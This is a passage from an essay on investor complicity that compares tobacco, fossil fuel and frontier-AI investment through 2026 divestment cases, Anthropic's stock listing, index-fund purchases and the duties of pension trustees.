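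An investor in 1970 who knew that smoking killed people might still not have known what tobacco executives were writing in private memos, most of which became public only in the 1990s. He would share less blame for the executives' deception than for the harm cigarettes did. By 1989, however, shareholders had good reason to distrust a company that still denied that smoking killed people, and Harvard counted such denials against the companies.

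Anthropic has done almost the opposite by warning buyers that some people fear a catastrophe. Its investors cannot claim that the company hid the possibility, though any lab could still mislead them about particular test results. They can argue that informed people, including many whom no lab pays, disagree about how large the danger is. That defense would no longer hold, as the tobacco investor's no longer did, if independent researchers came to agree that the danger was serious and most of the remaining doubt came from the labs and their backers.

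### Princeton leaves oil and returns

In May 2021 Princeton's trustees set out to cut ties with companies that produce thermal coal or oil from tar sands, and with companies that spread disinformation about climate change. They chose these two fuels because both cause considerably more emissions than the alternatives, according to Princeton University (2021). A producer could avoid this by proving that it met a strict emissions standard. Princeton calls cutting ties in this way "dissociation" and reserves it for conduct that seriously contradicts the university's values. It can affect gifts, partnerships and recruitment as well as shares.

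In September 2022, Princeton's trustees named 90 coal and tar sands companies for dissociation, and the university's investment company, Princo, decided to sell its holdings in every publicly traded fossil fuel company. Princeton University's *Princeton dissociates from segments of fossil fuel industry* (2022) explains that the trustees set an "exceedingly high" bar for disinformation, partly because the university values open debate. They never named a company for spreading disinformation. Manufactured doubt is hard to condemn while it is still working, because outsiders have trouble telling it apart from honest disagreement. Critics of the tobacco companies had the same trouble until they could read the companies' internal memos.

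On 1 June 2026 Princo's president, Vincent Tuohey, ended the exclusion of oil and gas. In Princo's *Update on Net-Zero Endowment Goal* (2026), he argued that it was not obvious the exclusion had brought the endowment closer to net-zero emissions, and that the move to clean energy would require energy companies. He also wanted more flexibility while the university's finances were under strain. The exclusion of coal and tar sands remains because the trustees ordered it.

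Tuohey's predecessor, Andrew Golden, had said in 2023 that if the university community saw a moral obligation, Princeton should meet it even at a cost. "Our principles should not be for sale," he said (Tomlinson and Bonette, 2026, *Princeton Reverses Course on Fossil Fuel Divestment*).

As with Norway's technology shares, the cost of selling might justify owning oil shares but would not make Princeton less complicit. Tuohey would need to show that the exclusion was significantly reducing the money available for financial aid or research, and his letter does not show this.

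### Paying for the next oilfield

Fossil fuel companies use investors' money to find and extract fuel that people will burn for decades. The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension gave this as a reason for selling its shares in the largest oil and gas companies. Its investment chief, Anders Schelde, argued that when investors sell, companies have to pay more to raise money and so may drill less. But one fund's sale of existing shares can have very little effect on companies' financing costs or drilling.

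The argument is stronger against investors who supply new money. A campaigner quoted in Urgewald's *Investing in Climate Chaos 2026* (2026) says investing in the bonds of the Brazilian oil company Petrobras means backing expansion for longer than climate targets allow. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that one American gas terminal could go ahead because a BlackRock infrastructure fund committed $5 billion. If nobody else would have paid, that contribution was essential to the terminal.

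Someone who lends money to build a new terminal may therefore be more complicit than someone who holds existing shares in an oil company, although Sandbu generally excuses creditors and blames shareholders. Likewise, a fund that buys a cloud company's new bonds to pay for a data centre supplies more of what an AI lab needs than an investor who buys the company's existing shares.

### Harms that everyone produces together

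Climate change also raises a difficulty that tobacco does not, because nearly everyone contributes to it. Kutz's main principle does not cover the motorists who help to cause it. In *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, Garrath Williams (2018) draws on Kant's ethics to argue that people are complicit because taking part in a way of life gives it moral support. He accepts that one person's driving or flying makes no discernible difference and that there are no clear principals.

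He begins with Kant's notorious claim that you must not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro replies that honesty is part of a practice in which people deal with each other in good faith. The murderer has abandoned that practice, so telling him the truth follows the rule but defeats its purpose. So an ordinarily decent act can become complicit because of what other people are doing.

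Williams adds an example from Lucy Allais in which nobody has a good option. In a society that leaves some people to beg, a rich passer-by who refuses a beggar may leave him to starve. But if she gives him money, he still lacks what he is owed, a life that does not depend on a stranger's goodwill. Williams thinks citizens of rich countries are in a similar position over climate change. Even if they protest and cut their own emissions, they help sustain a way of life that will ruin other people's.

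He thinks people determined to extract the last of the fossil fuels are more culpable than people who deny the problem or consume wastefully. He also doubts that guilt and blame are the right responses. He thinks people should bring the charge of complicity mainly against themselves, as a first step towards changing how they live.

Investors cannot easily defend themselves by arguing that people are not to blame for what they cannot avoid. A commuter may have no way to get to work without petrol, but an investor can usually buy something other than a new Petrobras bond. Williams accepts that people can opt out of some collective harms, such as factory farming, and most investors can opt out too. For harms people cannot avoid, he admits that his argument can hardly remove the doubt about blame, and without blame his "complicity" differs from an accomplice's.

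His account fits AI poorly at present. A handful of labs build the most capable models, so there are clear principals, and most people could still manage without a chatbot. It would fit better if AI became as hard to avoid as petrol is for commuters.

### Three replies from the industry's investors

In 2013 Harvard's president, Drew Faust, refused to divest from fossil fuels. The university's *Fossil Fuel Divestment Statement* says she found "a troubling inconsistency" in boycotting energy companies as an investor while relying on them for heat, light and transport. But the customers' share of the blame does not reduce the investor's. People can also consistently use something they would rather not expand, just as villagers who depend on one unsafe bus can ride it to work and still refuse to pay for a second.

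Investors can also point out that fossil fuels do enormous good, which is much harder to say of cigarettes. But a benefit justifies a harm only if there is no less harmful way to get the benefit. Princeton's trustees applied roughly this test when they singled out coal and tar sands. The fund manager IFM Investors called gas a "transition fuel" when The Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked it about gas terminals. That is a fair defence where gas replaces coal, but not where it delays wind and solar power.

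Faust also argued that owners who keep their shares can press a company to change. Such pressure works badly on tobacco companies, because critics want them to give up their main product. Lewin reports that in spring 1990 American regulators required tobacco companies for the first time to let shareholders vote on proposals to leave the tobacco business by 2000, and that none passed. An oil company can in principle move into other kinds of energy, though Schelde concluded that the time for pressing the biggest oil companies was over. An AI lab should be easier to reform than either, since it can keep selling models while it tests them more carefully or develops new ones more slowly.

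But this defence, like Tallinn's, depends on having a real chance of influence. Harvard set a good example with tobacco. It put specific questions to the companies, considered their answers for about a year and then sold its shares.

### How many pledges have lasted

Stand.earth's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database* lists 1,731 institutions that manage about $40.76 trillion. That figure is the value of all their assets, not the amount they have sold, and the list includes any institution committed to "some level" of divestment, according to CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025). The dollar total may be out of date, because it was the same in November 2025, when the database listed 1,667 institutions.

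Several institutions have recently backed away from climate commitments or refused to divest. Canada's national pension manager dropped its net-zero commitment in May 2025, a decision Shift criticizes in *CPPIB abandons its net-zero commitment and its obligations to Canadians*. Queen's University in Ontario decided in December 2025 not to divest. Swansea University in Wales removed its ban on recruitment by fossil fuel companies in 2026 but kept its ban on tobacco companies, according to Montague (2026) in *Students horrified by uni oil and arms collab*.

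It is harder to tell whether Harvard has divested. In 2021 it announced that fossil fuel investments were not "prudent" and that it would let its remaining ones wind down. Harvard Magazine's *Has Harvard “Divested”?* (2021) points out that the announcement never used the word "divestment". Outside managers run nearly all of the endowment. Harvard published no climate report in 2025, and its 2026 report left out how much it still had in fossil fuels. It owns about 60% of a fund with shares in the oil company Sable Offshore, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Resumes Climate Updates After Skipping Report Last Year* (2026). Student campaigners accuse Harvard of breaking its promise, although Hernandez, Mancini and Santelli (2026), in *Harvard Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment. Has It Kept Its Promise?*, concede that such indirect holdings technically do not break it.

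Others have gone further. Varsity's *University begins divestment from banks financing fossil fuels* reported in June 2026 that Cambridge had begun moving money away from banks that finance fossil fuels. According to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Pension fund made $4 billion more by quitting oil*, the Quebec pension fund La Caisse says it has made close to $4 billion more by leaving oil than it would have by staying. That figure comes from comparing its renewable and transition investments with an index of energy companies, so it does not show that every fund would gain by selling.

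The exclusions that Princeton and Swansea kept were of products each university had singled out as especially harmful. Two cases prove little, but it makes sense that an exclusion adopted to manage a portfolio would be easier to drop when investment needs change.

### Comparing AI

The three industries differ on five points that matter to an investor:

| | Tobacco | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
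| Certainty of harm | Established by 1964 | Established, though its extent depends on future emissions | Informed people disagree about the chance of a catastrophe |
| Does normal use cause the harm? | Yes, mainly to the user | Yes, mainly to other people | Not for most uses of today's models |
| Benefits | Small | Very large | Large, and possibly much larger |
| Substitutes | People can live without it | Increasingly good but incomplete | Existing models, specialised systems or slower development |
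| Share of the stock market | Small | A few per cent | Very large, if chip and cloud companies count |

The AI investor's best defense is that the harm is uncertain. A tobacco investor in 1990 knew that the company's products would kill customers, whereas an investor in Anthropic may be financing something that never hurts anyone. This uncertainty makes the investment less wrong, but it is still wrong if exposing people to the danger is itself wrong.

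Investing in AI is also easier to defend because selling AI doesn't necessarily cause harm. Nobody can make a safe cigarette, but a lab might sell more and more AI while keeping the risk very low. An investor could therefore support a lab on condition that it takes certain precautions. This defence fails if the most capable systems are dangerous because of what they can do and nobody yet knows how to control them. A lab that built them anyway would be more like a tar sands company, because the danger would come with the product.

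Investors in AI, like investors in oil, need to show that the benefits they cite could not be had another way. People already get a lot out of existing models, so an investor paying for a more powerful one needs to explain what it will add, and why a specialised medical system or a slower lab could not provide it. The AI investor has a stronger case than the oil investor, because critics of fossil fuels can point to working solar farms, while the alternatives that critics of AI propose are mostly untried.

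The industry's share of the stock market matters only because it affects how much an investor would give up by refusing to invest. A university could drop tobacco with little financial effect. AI labs and the companies that supply their chips and computing power make up very roughly 30% of the value of America's 500 largest listed companies. A large fund would take a serious financial risk by avoiding all of them, but not by avoiding only Anthropic.

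Overall, AI is closer to fossil fuels than to tobacco, because it is very useful and mostly endangers people who didn't choose to buy it. But AI investors can still doubt the danger in good faith. Climate scientists settled the main question about fossil fuels long ago, and Williams thinks nobody has been able to doubt their answer in good faith for several decades.

### What AI investors do instead of selling

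As of early December 2026, there appears to be no organised campaign to divest from AI labs over the risk of catastrophe. Some individuals avoid the labs' shares, but AI has no counterpart to the student groups that pressed Harvard and Princeton to divest. One reason may be that most universities and pension funds could not buy or sell a lab's shares directly until recently.

Some investors are pressing the companies instead of divesting, mostly over financial concerns. On 30 November SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, announced shareholder proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. SOC Investment Group (2026) wants Amazon to report what it earns on its data centres, its own AI models and its stakes in AI labs. The group notes that Amazon will spend around $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, and that Amazon's free cash flow over the past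 year was minus $42 billion.

The Amazon proposal concerns the financial returns on AI, not its safety. It might slow AI down if the returns turned out to be poor, but good returns would encourage Amazon to spend more, so the proposal is a weak defence against complicity.

In October the group had also asked Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone Anthropic's flotation, and in November it urged investors to be cautious about buying. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions that the labs acknowledge a possible existential risk, but describes its own work as addressing risks to investors, such as heavy spending and poor governance.

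A coalition of other shareholders, managing $1.15 trillion, pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services, and Norway's oil fund backed the request (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). This is closer to what Harvard asked the tobacco companies. But Alphabet's founders control a majority of its votes, so other shareholders cannot pass a proposal without them. Outside shareholders could pass one at Amazon, but Amazon has almost no vote at Anthropic.

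Shareholders may find it harder even to make proposals. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission plans to rescind the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leave the matter to the states, and that investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom". SOC Investment Group opposes the change. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) reports that the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, has asked Oracle to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals and has settled with Microsoft on the same issue. If companies could ignore such proposals, small investors would have much less reason to keep their shares in the hope of making AI safer.

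## Pension savers and index funds

On 14 October 2026 Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, wrote to Dario Amodei asking Anthropic to pause its stock market listing. Levine oversees the pensions of more than 750,000 people, including teachers, police officers and firefighters. A little of their money was already in Anthropic, and more would follow if the company listed, though few of them would have called themselves investors in an AI lab.

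### Levine's letter

Levine wanted Anthropic to address concerns about its governance, safety and pace of work before its IPO, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He noted that Amodei had himself called for the industry to slow down, and argued that the timing of the IPO called for the same caution. The pension funds held $330 billion at the end of August and had only about $7 million in Anthropic, according to Eastmoney's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026). Wallstreetcn, citing Levine's interview with CNBC, reported that they held this stake through private markets.

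That figure was likely to grow. The pensions invest in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 of the largest American listed companies, and Levine's spokesperson said they would automatically become long-term investors in Anthropic once it joined the index funds. So Levine was asking Anthropic not to list shares that his own funds would have to buy.

Anthropic contacted the New York City Comptroller within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), which reported no outcome. He repeated his warning shortly before the listing, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). Anthropic still went ahead with the listing.

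Levine had tried something similar in May, when he, New York State's comptroller and the head of California's largest public pension fund objected to SpaceX's plans for governing itself as a listed company. Together the three represented more than $1 trillion, according to NYC Comptroller (2026). SpaceX listed the following month. A company with plenty of other buyers for its shares can go public without satisfying even very large pension funds.

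### Four dollars in Anthropic

Suppose a teacher's share of the pension system is worth $200,000, and the $7 million is spread evenly over everybody's savings. Her stake in Anthropic is then:

$200,000 × $7,000,000 / $330,000,000,000 ≈ $4

Even this overstates her connection to the lab. A New York teacher's main pension depends on salary and years of service, and the city has to make up any shortfall. She will receive the same pension whether Anthropic triples in value or collapses. Philosophers who think people should give up what they gain from a wrong would therefore ask little of her.

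Her stake through the index will be bigger. Suppose $60,000 of her share follows the Russell 3000 and Anthropic makes up 0.2% of it:

$60,000 × 0.002 = $120

That is thirty times as much, but it may help Anthropic less. If a private fund used her $4 to buy new shares, Anthropic received the money and could spend it on chips. An index fund buys its shares from other investors, so Anthropic receives none of the money.

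### From the saver to the lab

At least two groups handled her $4. The pension board committed money to a private fund, and the fund's managers chose the companies. Such managers usually put in less than 5% of the money themselves, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*. Pension boards typically promise the rest before they know which companies the managers will pick. A board that signed up in 2019 could not have known it would finance Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. But the board can't claim the same ignorance when those managers ask it to invest in their next fund.

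The $120 will instead go through funds that have promised to follow an index. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, a list of 100 large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, before trading opens on 21 December 2026. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion follow that list, and they may have to buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* (Parekh, 2026) reports that JPMorgan expects twice as much, and compares the funds to geese on a foie gras farm because they have to take the shares whatever the price.

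| Who | What they know | What they choose | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Probably not that she has any stake in Anthropic | Almost nothing | Only by leaving her job |
| Pension board | Which funds and indexes it uses, and later what they hold | The private funds and the indexes | Yes, before it commits the money, or by asking for exclusions |
| Private fund manager | A great deal about the lab | Which lab to back and at what price | Yes |
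| Index fund manager | What is on the list | Very little | Not while the fund promises to follow the list |
| Index provider | The company's size and where it trades | The rules for joining the list | Yes, by writing different rules |

An index provider's rules decide what index funds buy, although the provider does not handle anyone's savings. Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell indexes, both changed their rules in 2026 to let large new companies in sooner, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)* (Terzo, 2026) explains that an S&P 500 rule could keep Anthropic out of that index for at least 12 months. Of two people who each think they have "bought the market", one could therefore own Anthropic at Christmas and the other not. Neither can avoid the company completely,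 because the S&P 500 includes Amazon and Alphabet, which together own more than a quarter of Anthropic.

Index funds may also have helped Anthropic raise money before they bought any of its shares. Two days before trading began, Business Standard reported an estimate by the bank Berenberg that funds following the main indexes could buy more than $19 billion of the shares within a month. Investors who expect many funds to have to buy shares will pay more for them beforehand. If that expectation raised the flotation price, most of the extra money went to Anthropic, so index savers may have contributed more through the expectation of their purchases than they will through the purchases themselves.

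### Does blame fade with distance?

Many people would say that the teacher is too far from the lab to share any blame for what it does. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made this idea more precise by arguing that you have usually not caused a harm if someone else's later free and deliberate act brings it about. On this view, if you leave dry leaves by a fence and a stranger deliberately sets fire to them, the stranger burned down the fence. Lepora and Goodin's proximity factor is milder, since other people's later choices only reduce a contributor's blame.

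Philosophers call the people in between "intervening agents", a term Michael Zimmerman used in the title of a 1985 article. On his view, every willing participant in a wrong is fully responsible, so there is little reason to think each person's blame shrinks merely because more people took part.

Distance from a harm cannot alone determine complicity in it, as a Chinese murder plot shows. In 2013 a property developer, Tan Youhui, paid a man 2 million yuan to have a business rival killed. That man hired a second for half the sum, the second hired a third, and so on until the job reached a fifth man, who was offered 100,000 yuan. He thought this was too little for a murder, so he instead persuaded the victim to pose for a photograph bound and gagged. In 2019 a court convicted all six men of attempted murder and gave the longest sentence to Tan, who was furthest from the victim.

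Each of the five hired men could have refused, and the last one did, but nobody would say this makes Tan less guilty than if there had been only one. Tan knew what he was paying for and wanted it done. The teacher knows nothing about Anthropic's place in her pension and has given nobody any instructions. Those differences would excuse her just as well if she were only one step away.

Distance can still matter as evidence of what somebody could foresee. Suppose you give money to a cousin, who may lend it to a friend, who may spend it on a gun. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, there is a one in four chance that your gift buys a gun. The steps in an index fund are much more certain. Once trustees tell a manager to follow the Russell 3000, they can predict that the manager will buy Anthropic shares when Anthropic joins the index. If proximity depends on how many free choices other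 people make afterwards, the manager's decision barely counts as one, and the trustees are closer to the purchase than they appear.

### How to launder blame

Someone might still prefer a simple rule under which each step halves responsibility. Suppose the pension system invests through a "fund of funds", which divides its money among several venture funds. There are then four steps between the teacher and the lab. If the lab's responsibility is 1, the venture fund has a half, the fund of funds a quarter, the pension system an eighth and the teacher a sixteenth:

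1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16

If responsibility halves at each step, investors can easily reduce theirs by adding shell companies. Suppose the venture fund's managers set up three, each of which owns the next, and buy their Anthropic shares through the last. The fund is then four steps from the lab instead of one, so its responsibility falls from a half to a sixteenth. Everyone behind the fund becomes less responsible too, and the teacher's responsibility falls to 1/128. Yet the managers are still investing the same money in the same lab for the same reasons.

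Counting only the steps at which somebody makes a choice would not be enough to repair the rule. It would exclude the shell companies, since the same managers control all of them. But a fund could still add a step by hiring an independent adviser to choose the investments with the best returns and asking him never to mention what he buys. The fund would be no less at fault, just as a jeweller who buys diamonds through a middleman to avoid hearing where they come from is no better than one who deals with the mine, and arranging not to know is arguably a further fault.

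Dividing a fixed total of blame among everyone involved would be no better, because a longer chain would then reduce the lab's blame as well as the teacher's. Her real excuse is that she neither knew nor chose, which reduces her blame to zero on Lepora and Goodin's formula, rather than to a sixteenth.

### Who could have decided otherwise?

A better approach is to assign responsibility by discretion rather than assume that it shrinks evenly along the chain. People had discretion if they could have found out what the money would do and could have sent it elsewhere. By this standard, the private fund's managers bear the most responsibility because they studied the lab and picked it. The pension board bears less, and the index fund's manager bears little.

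This approach is hard to apply when everybody claims to be following a rule. The index manager has to follow the list, the provider applies its published method, and the trustees say they are only buying the market. But people wrote each of these rules and can change them. Nasdaq rewrote its own this year and had a commercial reason to, since quick entry to a popular index makes an exchange more attractive to companies choosing where to list. Nasdaq could fairly answer that an index is meant to measure the market and that leaving out disliked companies would spoil the measurement. That is a good reason to keep the list neutral, but trustees need a different reason to buy everything on it.

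Levine's spokesperson called the coming purchases automatic, but they are automatic only because the boards follow the index without making an exception for Anthropic. Large pension systems can usually tell their managers to exclude particular companies. In 2021, for example, three of New York City's five systems decided to sell their fossil fuel shares. Each system has its own board, so Levine could propose an exclusion but could not order one alone.

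Boards have to act earlier with private funds. The Business and Human Rights Centre and three partner organisations studied how pension money reaches companies that develop what they call high-risk AI. They identified 32 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose generative AI was being developed, marketed or positioned for military use. They examined the companies' investors and found at least 182 pension funds, 79 public and 103 private, that had provided money through their "investment pipelines". They write that teachers and nurses appear to be funding such technology without knowing it.

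The study uses "high-risk" to mean military use, so it is not about labs causing a global catastrophe. Its count of funds also gives one with a few thousand dollars in a lab the same weight as one with hundreds of millions. A fund on the list may have committed its money years before its managers bought into any of the 32 companies. The study is good evidence that the chain from savers to AI companies is common, but it does not show how much any particular board is to blame.

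The study is more useful on what boards can do. It argues that investors in private funds could ask managers about military uses of AI, since they already negotiate fees and insist on lists of excluded investments, although they often say that they are only "limited partners" and must leave decisions to the managers. A board worried about catastrophe could likewise ask which labs the managers might back and what safeguards they would require. If the managers refuse to answer, the board can invest with somebody else. Some boards might hesitate to do so now, because several of the biggest American public pension plans stand to gain from Anthropic, according to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*.

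### Trustees who must put members first

Trustees have a defence that ordinary investors lack, because they invest other people's money. A trustee who gave up good returns to ease his own conscience would do so at the savers' expense. In Pension Policy International's *US. Mark Levine's Priorities at the NYC Pension System*, Levine calls protecting retirement assets his "No. 1 obligation" and says he takes maximising returns for the risk very seriously.

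Courts have sometimes held trustees strictly to their members' financial interests. In 1984 the judge Robert Megarry ruled against the miners' leader Arthur Scargill and other trustees of a British coal industry pension scheme, who wanted it to stop making new investments overseas or in fuels that competed with coal. He said trustees who personally object to tobacco or weapons must still invest in them if that would serve the members' financial interests better.

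Even so, the law leaves trustees more room than this suggests. The Law Commission, which advises on the law of England and Wales, concluded in 2014 that trustees may act on an ethical concern if they have good reason to think members share it and if doing so does not risk significant financial harm. Leaving out one lab would easily meet the second condition. If Anthropic made up 0.2% of an index and then tripled in value, a fund without it would miss a gain of 0.4%. Trustees accept bigger differences whenever they choose one index over another. The difference from leaving out every company that supplies or owns a lab would be too large to defend in this way.

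The first test is harder to pass, because three-quarters of a million people will not agree about AI. Trustees could still ask them for their views, but probably few boards have.

The argument from returns is even weaker for a teacher with a fixed pension. Some New York City workers sued over the fossil fuel sales, and in 2024 a judge dismissed the case because their pensions would be the same either way. Good returns mainly spare the city's taxpayers from paying in more, which is a respectable aim but not quite the same as protecting teachers.

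Trustees' duty to their members also has a moral limit, whatever the law permits, because a duty to one person does not entitle you to wrong another. A bodyguard should put his client first, but he may not push a child into the road to clear the way. If a lab wrongs people by endangering them, trustees cannot justify helping it merely by pointing out that they promised to earn money for their members. That promise explains why they should not be generous with members' savings, but refusing to help endanger strangers is not generosity.

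Many trustees try to reconcile the two by treating danger as a financial risk. Levine warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly hurt Anthropic's share price, according to Jiemian News. The Business and Human Rights Centre argues more broadly that pension funds own a slice of the whole economy and so have a duty to protect the conditions their members depend on. This makes sense for a 25-year-old teacher, who will need a functioning society in 2066. But one fund's refusal to invest would do very little to protect her, so the financial argument is a better reason for funds to press for regulation together than for any of them to sell. It also gives an odd account of what is wrong, because if an AI system killed a million people, the main objection would be the deaths rather than the fall in the share price.

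### What savers owe together

Even if savers are not to blame, they may still have a responsibility to act. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, writing about sweatshops, distinguished blame for a past wrong from a responsibility to help change the arrangements that keep producing such wrongs. She thought that people who take part in these arrangements share this responsibility even if they have done nothing wrong, and that they can meet it only by acting with others. How much each person should do depends partly on their power and on whether they already belong to a group that could act.

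That last condition makes a great difference to savers. Lawford-Smith argues that the world's consumers cannot be responsible as a group for what they cause together, because they have no way to make decisions together. The same is true of everyone who owns a Nasdaq-100 fund, but New York's teachers have a union and elect three of the seven members of their pension board. They could ask candidates whether the pension system should own shares in AI labs, and under what conditions.

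Young's view suits the teacher with $4 in Anthropic better than assigning her a fraction of the blame. On this view, she should answer a survey or vote in a board election, which is in proportion to her power, and she is not accused of endangering anybody. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that people who keep ignoring a responsibility deserve blame for that at some point. Nussbaum seems right, but the blame would be for neglecting a civic duty, like never voting, and would be much milder than the blame for financing a dangerous lab. A union official who sits on the board and never raises the subject would deserve more blame than the teacher.

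Savers who choose their own funds fall somewhere between the teacher and a person who buys Anthropic's shares directly. Somebody who buys a Nasdaq-100 fund through an online broker can look up what it holds and sell it the same day. They have more discretion than the teacher, but less reason than the direct buyer to study any one company.

Boards have more power if they act together. In *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026), Levine says he will join other public treasurers in pressing American companies, both directly and through outside managers. The SpaceX letter suggests that such pressure may achieve little once a flotation is under way. But OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and index funds will probably have to buy its shares soon afterwards. Trustees have notice of this and still have time to ask members what they want.
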